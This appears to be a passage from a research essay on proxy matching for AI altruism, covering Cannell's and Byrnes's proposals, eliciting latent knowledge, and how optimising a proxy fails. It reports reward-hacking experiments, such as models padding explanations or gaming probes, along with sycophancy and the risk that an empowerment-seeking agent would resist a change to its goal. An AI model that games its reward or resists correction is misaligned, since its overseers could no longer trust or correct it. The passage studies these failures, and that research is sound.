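This dispute matters less for Cannell than for psychologists. A preference for top-heavy patterns could still work as a proxy if faces are the main top-heavy things babies see. A bigger problem is that one preference fading as another appears does not show that the first circuit located the second. The inborn detector may only have kept the baby looking at faces, as in the simpler explanation for chicks.

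None of these experiments measured altruism either. A chick that follows its mother gets warmth and protection, and a baby can recognise a face without caring what the person wants. Newly hatched tortoises also prefer face-like patterns, although they get no care from their parents. Faces are also visible, whereas an engineer would struggle to write a simple detector for whether someone got what they wanted.

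### Byrnes's account of social instincts

In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes calls proxy matching "very much on the right track". His own account relies on supervised learning, with a simple innate circuit providing the labels.

Byrnes begins with goslings in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022). Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude detector in the gosling's brainstem reacts to anything roughly mother-like. Its signal trains a predictor to give a high score to whatever the gosling is looking at. When this window closes, the training stops for good and the predictor keeps what it has learned. He stresses that this is speculation and that he knows little about geese.

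A reader pointed out that the gosling's other representations keep changing after the window closes, so a fixed predictor should slowly become less accurate. The same could happen to a successor that keeps learning after the handover. Byrnes considered letting the predictor train itself on cases where it is already more than 95 per cent confident. He thought this might keep it responding to the mother, or might lead it to respond to odd patterns in noise, because no independent signal would correct it.

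Byrnes extends the account to people in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), which he revised as a 2026 paper of the same name. Crude detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking trigger a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking about a person". For a fraction of a second, this signal disconnects the brain's concepts of feelings from what its own body is feeling. The brain then activates whichever of these concepts it associates with the other person.

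His example is an employee with a tyrannical boss, Zoe. One predictor of stress learns from what the employee sees, and responds whenever Zoe approaches because conversations with her are stressful. A second predictor learns only while the employee is attending to their own bodily feelings. It learns to associate the concept of stress with being stressed, so when the employee looks at Zoe, it responds if she seems stressed. The two predictors differ in their inputs and in when they learn, which suggests one way for developers to keep a successor's feelings about a person separate from its estimate of that person's feelings.

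In this account, a correct reading of someone's feelings can produce either compassion or spite, depending on whether another circuit classes the person as a friend or an enemy. A friend's pleasure is rewarding, while an enemy's is unpleasant. Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors, but much less confident about this circuit.

He also argues that such instincts can respond directly only to what others feel, because the brainstem can recognize a racing heart but not a saxophone. If Cannell's successor learned to care in the same way, it would start by caring about how people feel, which may not reflect whether they get what they want.

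### A wrong match in eight episodes

Suppose a successor in the fruit game has learned two features. One is on when the partner gets the fruit it wants, and the other is on when the partner looks pleased. The two features match in seven of eight training episodes. The proxy comes from an older network, and nobody is quite sure what it detects.

| Episodes | Partner gets its fruit | Partner looks pleased | Proxy |
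|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes | On |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Off |
| 5 | No | Yes | On |
| 6, 7, 8 | No | No | Off |

The proxy's correlation is 0.50 with getting the fruit and 0.77 with looking pleased, so matching selects the wrong feature. If the proxy had been off in episode 5, the correlations would have been 0.77 with getting the fruit and 0.60 with looking pleased, and matching would have selected the right one.

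At least two kinds of proxy would produce these outputs. The proxy might detect a partner that is standing still, since partners usually stop once they have their fruit. That would explain the outputs in episode 4, where the partner kept walking, and episode 5, where it stopped to smile at a juggler. The proxy might instead detect smiles, and have missed the one in episode 4 because the partner had its back turned.

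Repeating the same eight episodes a thousand times would leave the correlations unchanged. Developers need episodes in which the two features disagree. In episodes 9 and 10, a tired partner gets its fruit and stands still with a blank face. In episodes 11 and 12, a partner without fruit smiles at a friend as it walks by. Over all twelve episodes, the correlations become:

| What the proxy detects | Proxy in 9 and 10 | Proxy in 11 and 12 | Correlation with getting the fruit | Correlation with looking pleased |
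|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | On | Off | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Smiling | Off | On | 0.00 | 0.85 |

The new episodes separate the two features in both cases, but with the smile detector they make the wrong match look even better. In a simulated world, developers know which partners got their fruit, so they could see that the smile detector was wrong in all four new episodes and discard it before matching anything to it. They might still miss a third feature that agrees with getting the fruit in all twelve episodes, such as "the partner gets its fruit while the successor is watching".

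Byrnes expects some mismatch like this no matter what developers do. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, he suggests treating the proxy, the settings and the training world as a single procedure, and asking whether people would share the resulting system's goals.

### What is true and what a person would believe

Developers can reject a bad proxy only if they know what really happened. In 2021, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, described the harder case, where people cannot check an AI system's answer, as the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting the system to reveal what it knows.

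In the group's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system may be able to predict this, so researchers train a readout to report from the system's activations whether the diamond is still there, using cases where they are sure of the answer. One possible readout reports whether the system represents the diamond as still there. Another predicts whether a person watching the camera would believe it is. The two readouts give the same answers in the training cases and differ only when the camera is misleading.

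"Looks pleased" is a similar stand-in for "gets its fruit". In simulated worlds, developers can stage some of the misleading cases, for example by having someone tell a partner that its fruit is waiting at home when it isn't. But they can only stage deceptions they can think of and recognise, and a successor may understand its world better than they do.

A capable successor might learn to predict the proxy itself, which would complicate proxy matching. A feature for "the proxy will be on" would have a correlation of 1 with the proxy, even where the proxy is wrong, and so would match it better than any feature for what the partner wants. Hiding the proxy's output from the successor may not prevent this, since both receive the same observations. This is a good reason to match early, before the successor can model the proxy well, although it may not have a good model of its partner by then either.

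### The agent's own empowerment as a proxy

Cannell has also suggested a proxy that doesn't have to come from an older network. His agents begin by pursuing their own empowerment, so they already have some way of estimating it. Because empowerment is defined the same way for everyone, an agent could imagine itself in someone else's place and estimate the options it would have there. It could then search its model of that person for the feature that correlates best with this estimate.

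His example is death, which he thinks people come to fear only once they learn that they will die. By simulating others as themselves, they can then work out that others fear it too. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* similarly suggests that a brain could use its own emotional circuits as the proxy when it simulates someone else's experience.

This would save developers from extracting anything, and the proxy would improve as the agent did. But it assumes that others can do what the agent can. In the game with locked doors, an agent with a key might imagine itself in the place of a partner without one, and wrongly count the squares behind the door among the partner's options. An AI system that can read any document and work all night could overestimate people's options in the same way, and see no need to help them.

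If the agent and its partner usually share the same rooms and keys, their empowerment will rise and fall together. The feature for the agent's own empowerment might then match the proxy best, since the proxy uses the same machinery. The agent would still pursue its own power after its supposed change from selfish to altruistic, and in ordinary episodes its behaviour might look much the same as an altruistic agent's. Developers would need episodes in which one gains empowerment as the other loses it, such as when the agent can hand over its only key.

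## What happens when a successor optimises the proxy

A proxy can be accurate in every situation where researchers have tested it and still fail once a successor acts on it. The successor looks for outcomes with high scores, and some outcomes score highly only because the proxy is wrong about them. How hard the successor looks depends on what developers use the proxy for:

| Use | In the fruit game | Search for high scores |
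|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Researchers read the score to check whether the partner is getting what it wants | None, as long as nobody selects behaviour by the score |
| Training reward | Behaviour that scores well becomes more common | Many small changes over the whole of training |
| Planner's goal | Before each move, the successor imagines many futures and picks the one that scores highest | A new search at every decision |

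Some uses fall in between. *Is Interpretability All We Need?* suggests monitoring a language model's activations for signs that it is playing a villain, and discarding its text, such as a plan for a disarmament conference, if those signs appear. This is a mild form of selection, because it keeps only text that the readout doesn't flag.

### A new goal for an existing planner

Cannell has the most demanding use in mind. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, he suggests replacing the agent's core utility function with a weighted average of the utilities it predicts for others:

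U(plan) = w₁u₁(plan) + w₂u₂(plan) + … + wₙuₙ(plan), where the weights add up to 1.

Here u₁ is the agent's prediction of how much one external agent would like the plan's outcome, u₂ is its prediction for another, and so on. Cannell says in a footnote that the weights should depend on how aligned each external agent is, for game-theoretic reasons, and perhaps on how accurately the successor models it. A villager who helps her neighbours would then count for more than one who robs them. Cannell doesn't say how to calculate the weights.

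Averaging over many people gives little protection against one bad estimate. Suppose two villagers have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the successor predicts utilities of 2 and 5 for an ordinary plan, so U is 3.2. For a strange plan, its model of the second villager wrongly outputs 50. If the first villager's utility is still 2, U is 21.2, and the successor prefers the strange plan.

John Wentworth describes a related idea, retargeting the search, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Developers would find the network's concept for whatever they want it to pursue, find the process it uses to search for plans, and point that process at the concept. He guesses that a network will represent "user intention" more readily than "human values", and expects developers would have to repeat the retargeting during training, while the search process is still developing. *The Pointer Resolution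 Problem* adds that even if the network has concepts for what people care about, they could be very fuzzy.

Both proposals assume that the agent has a planner that can work towards different goals, and a place where developers can insert a goal. This is partly a design choice for Cannell, who imagines an agent built with a planning system and a utility module, whereas Wentworth predicts that training will produce this structure by itself.

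Readers of Wentworth's post challenged this assumption. No planner can consider every plan, so it relies on shortcuts to choose which to examine, and training may tailor those shortcuts to the original goal. One reader imagined retargeting the chess program Stockfish from winning to having as many pawns as possible. The search would still run, but its shortcuts for judging whether a move helps to win would be useless, and someone would have to recompute its endgame tables.

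Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for instance, the straight-line distance to the destination is a useful guide wherever the destination is. He also pointed out that people take on new goals all the time. Within a couple of years, a colleague of his had built a prototype office, dealt with neighbours' complaints about a party and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. Another reader came to accept that a trained network could have a planner like this, but still expected most of its competence to be specific to its training.

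The available experiments don't settle the matter. Kobayashi and colleagues could redirect a network by switching on add-ons, but only towards subgoals it had already learned. In the maze experiments with GPT-OSS-20B, researchers found no compact goal representation that controlled the model's moves. An agent raised in Cannell's way would also spend its early life pursuing its own empowerment, and many of its shortcuts might therefore be ways to gain power.

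McCluskey doubts that developers could easily change a utility function. In *Blog post review*, he also expects the AI system to resist the change if developers wait too long, though he is "not nervous enough to reject the basic idea". An agent that still pursues its own empowerment would have reason to resist. If it can predict that it will give its power away after the change, a plan that prevents the change will score better by its current goal. This is another reason not to switch too late, besides the timing problem that Cannell calls tricky.

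### Why the best-scoring option disappoints

Suppose the change succeeds and the successor ranks its options by the proxy's score. Each option has a true value V to the partner, and the proxy adds an error E:

score = V + E.

Let V and E be independent, each following a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning option scores about 4.6. Its expected true value is

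expected V = score × (variance of V) / (variance of V + variance of E),

which is half the score, or 2.3. The successor picked this option partly because it was good and partly because the proxy overrated it. If the error had twice the standard deviation, the winner would score 7.2 and be worth only 1.4.

This is disappointing but not dangerous. An average option is worth 0, and with a perfect proxy the successor would have found one worth 3.2, so it still does the partner a lot of good. Comparing more options keeps helping.

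That changes if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose, for example, that the proxy is exactly right about all but one option in 10,000, and for those exceptions it adds an error of up to a million, unrelated to the option's true value. In the fruit game, such an error might occur when a partner gets stuck in a wall in a position the old network never saw.

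| Options compared | True value of the winner, normal error | True value of the winner, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

The proxy with rare errors is better when there are few options. Among 100,000 options, it will make about ten huge errors, so one of the misjudged options will almost certainly score highest, and its expected value is the same as that of an option picked at random. Researchers who tested this proxy on 1,000 options would most likely see no errors. A more capable successor would compare more options, so a proxy that worked well in one generation could fail in the next.

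The calculation assumes that the proxy's errors are unrelated to true value. In practice, the result could be worse if the outcomes the proxy overrates are also bad for the partner. An estimate of empowerment is no safer, as the board of useless switches showed.

### When the score rises and the true value falls

The best-known measurements come from language models, which developers often train with a reward model. The reward model learns from people's choices between answers, then grades new answers in their place. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that as training pushed a language model harder towards a high grade, the grade kept rising while the true quality of its answers peaked and then fell. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that "true quality" in that study was the score from another, fixed reward model that stood in for people.

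Researchers still use this design because it lets them measure the gap. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a model with 70 billion parameters stands in for the human judges. Proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learn from up to 300,000 of its comparisons and then select the best of N answers.

Sycophancy may be an everyday example of the same problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models learn to give higher scores to answers that mirror the user's views, and that training then reinforces those answers. A reward model is a proxy for what people want, although it learns from their explicit choices rather than from observing how they live.

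A recent experiment avoids the need for a stand-in judge. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of rules that allow or block an AI agent's requests. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, with only 124,416 combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features caused any decision. A language model with 4 billion parameters had to explain decisions, and its true score depended on naming the features that mattered and no others. The researchers trained it for 150 steps on the true score or on one of several flawed versions. Its true score before training was 0.731.

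| Training reward | Score on that reward afterwards | True score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| True score (two runs) | 0.838 and 0.905 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Are the named features enough to determine the decision? | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Did the model name the features that mattered? | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Did it state the right decision? | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The rewards in the second and third rows don't change when the model lists unnecessary features, so it learned to list more of them. In one case it named eight features when only three determined the decision. The reward in the last row failed because the model nearly always stated the right decision, so its attempts usually earned the same reward and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

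Other flaws did no harm. A reward that couldn't distinguish between closely related features still raised the true score to 0.844 in one run and 0.806 in another. What mattered was whether the flaw changed which of two explanations got the higher score. Arunkumar and colleagues measured this before training as

selection error = probability that the reward prefers the worse of two explanations.

The error rate was 0.03 to 0.05 for the harmless reward, 0.21 for the reward in the table's second row, and 0.50, no better than chance, for the reward that checked only the decision. Together with the direction of the errors and a short trial run, the error rate predicted how each reward would fail. It didn't reliably predict how badly, because the amount of damage varied between setups. The reward in the second row did some damage in all ten repeat runs, and clearly more than chance in seven.

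Researchers could check a proxy for a partner's values in the same way in a simulated world, by giving it pairs of outcomes and counting how often it ranked the outcome that was worse for the partner above the other. But the test set in this experiment deliberately included explanations padded with extra features. A check that used only ordinary games would miss any error that appears only in the unusual outcomes a successor would seek out.

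### Probes and features as rewards

Cannell's proxy would be a readout of a network's internal model rather than a separate grader. The largest experiment of this kind comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to make Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT hallucinate less, that is, present fewer false statements as fact. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to label factual claims as true or false, and trained probes to predict the labels from Gemma's activations. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to correct or withdraw it. Two other probes graded these attempts. Their scores, multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance, became the reward for about 360 training steps.

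The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text. The new model learns only which text scored well, because the training signal can't pass back to it through the probes. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) does pass a training signal back through its decoder to adjust a model's weights.

The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of this, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. The rest came from finding and fixing claims as the model wrote, which also made its later claims more accurate. The untrained model produced 31 per cent fewer hallucinations when it used the same probes to find and fix its claims, so training accounts for somewhat less than half of the total reduction. The model made about 63 claims per answer both before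 and after training, so it didn't become more accurate by saying less. Its results on standard tests hardly changed.

Training against a readout can make it less reliable, and *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* raises this worry about Goodfire's approach. In this case the reward probes still worked. When Prasad and colleagues used them to pick the best of 32 corrections, the success rate was about the same whether the probes read the trained model's own activations or those of the frozen copy. That comparison used one training run. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a post about the work, concludes that training changed the model's behaviour far more easily than its representations. Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might reverse this.

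Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final count of hallucinations. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, the probes would learn to reward it and the count would miss it. The team checked many of the labels by hand, which makes a large error of this sort less likely.

A much smaller experiment failed badly. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, used a model with half a billion parameters that combines given numbers to reach a target, such as (97 − 46 + 11) = 62. Anyone can check these answers exactly. A linear probe on the model's activations distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. The pair then used this probe in several ways:

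| Use of the probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Pick the best of 16 answers | Accuracy rose from 55 to 67 per cent |
| Sole training reward | Accuracy fell from 57 to 32 per cent, while the probe's average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 |
| Training reward, multiplied by the exact checker's score | Accuracy of 61 per cent, against 58 with the checker alone |
| Choose which half of the attempts to learn from, with the checker as reward | Accuracy of 60 per cent, against 58 |

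The small gains in the last two rows could be due to chance, but neither method led to a collapse. However, both methods rely on the exact checker, and no such checker exists for what a person wants.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also trained an earlier version of the model on the probe's score alone. Its arithmetic was usually wrong, but all of its answers used at least three of seven stock features of careful reasoning, such as "step by step" or "therefore", compared with 15 per cent of answers from the model trained with the exact checker. Careful phrasing and correct arithmetic tended to occur together in the answers used to train the probe, so the probe had learned to respond partly to the phrasing. Similarly, a probe for "the partner gets what it wants" could respond partly to the partner standing still.

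So a readout that is almost perfect before training can become nearly useless as a reward. The experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why Goodfire's probes kept working and this one didn't. Yeung and Ramaswamy reloaded their reading copy from the latest version of the model as training went on, rather than keeping it fixed. Their model was also far smaller, and careful phrasing may have been much easier for it to learn than arithmetic. Gemma could already write decent corrections, so doing the task properly may have been the easiest way to score well.

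*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* comes closest to using a readout as a planner's goal. A simulated robot chose between candidate action sequences by the activity of sparse-autoencoder features that a small pilot had linked to success. The chosen sequences scored much higher than random ones, but the robot completed its task in only one of four episodes, the same as when it chose at random. Without either intervention, it completed all four. Four episodes are too few to measure the damage, but they show that a search can raise an internal score without improving task success.

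### Remedies

Freezing both the proxy and the network it reads stops the successor from raising its score by rearranging its own activations, but the successor can still find behaviour that the proxy wrongly scores highly. In the experiment on access rules, the flawed rewards were fixed programs, and the model still learned to pad its explanations. A frozen proxy also learns nothing new, while the successor that relies on it may become much more capable.

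**Retraining.** Developers can instead label the successor's new behaviour and refit the proxy, so that each round removes errors the successor has found. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes refitting a linear probe this way during training to estimate a language model's expected reward, using the actual reward as the label. In a simulated world, the inhabitants' known goals could provide the labels, but developers have no such labels for real people. Retraining also comes too late if a planner's first serious mistake is irreversible.

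An ensemble of several proxies is better than a single proxy if they make different mistakes. In the example with normal errors, averaging four proxies with independent errors raises the true value of the best of 1,000 options from 2.3 to 2.9. If half of the error variance is common to all four, the value rises only to 2.5, and adding more proxies can't raise it above about 2.6. For rare huge errors, the lowest score works better than the average, because two independent proxies would both make such an error on the same option only once in 100 million. But proxies that learned from the same simulated villagers would probably share many of their mistakes. Yeung and Ramaswamy mention ensembles as a known remedy but didn't test them.

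A successor could limit its optimisation by picking at random from the 1 per cent of options that the proxy rates highest, instead of always taking the top one. If the proxy greatly overrated ten of 100,000 options, the successor would then choose among 1,000 options, of which 990 are good. The expected true value would be about 2.6 instead of 0, though a successor with a perfect proxy could reach 4.4. Developers can also penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, or stop training early. Yeung and Ramaswamy applied a weak penalty of this kind and the model collapsed anyway. Stopping early would have prevented the collapse but raised accuracy by at most about a percentage point.

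Developers can keep some readouts out of training and use them only to check the result. Goodfire's probes for false claims played no part in the reward. In the trained model's text, 85 to 88 per cent of the claims they flagged were false, but the probes missed around 40 per cent of false claims. A reward model whose score developers can trace to a few features, like the one in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), could also help them see what a suspiciously high score is based on.

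A held-out readout is useful only if it fails in different situations from the proxy. If both give high scores when a partner stands still, a successor that ties its partner down will score well on both. Developers can also make the readout less reliable as a check by using it too often to choose between successors. If they train 50 successors and release the one with the highest held-out score, they are selecting partly for errors that raise that score.
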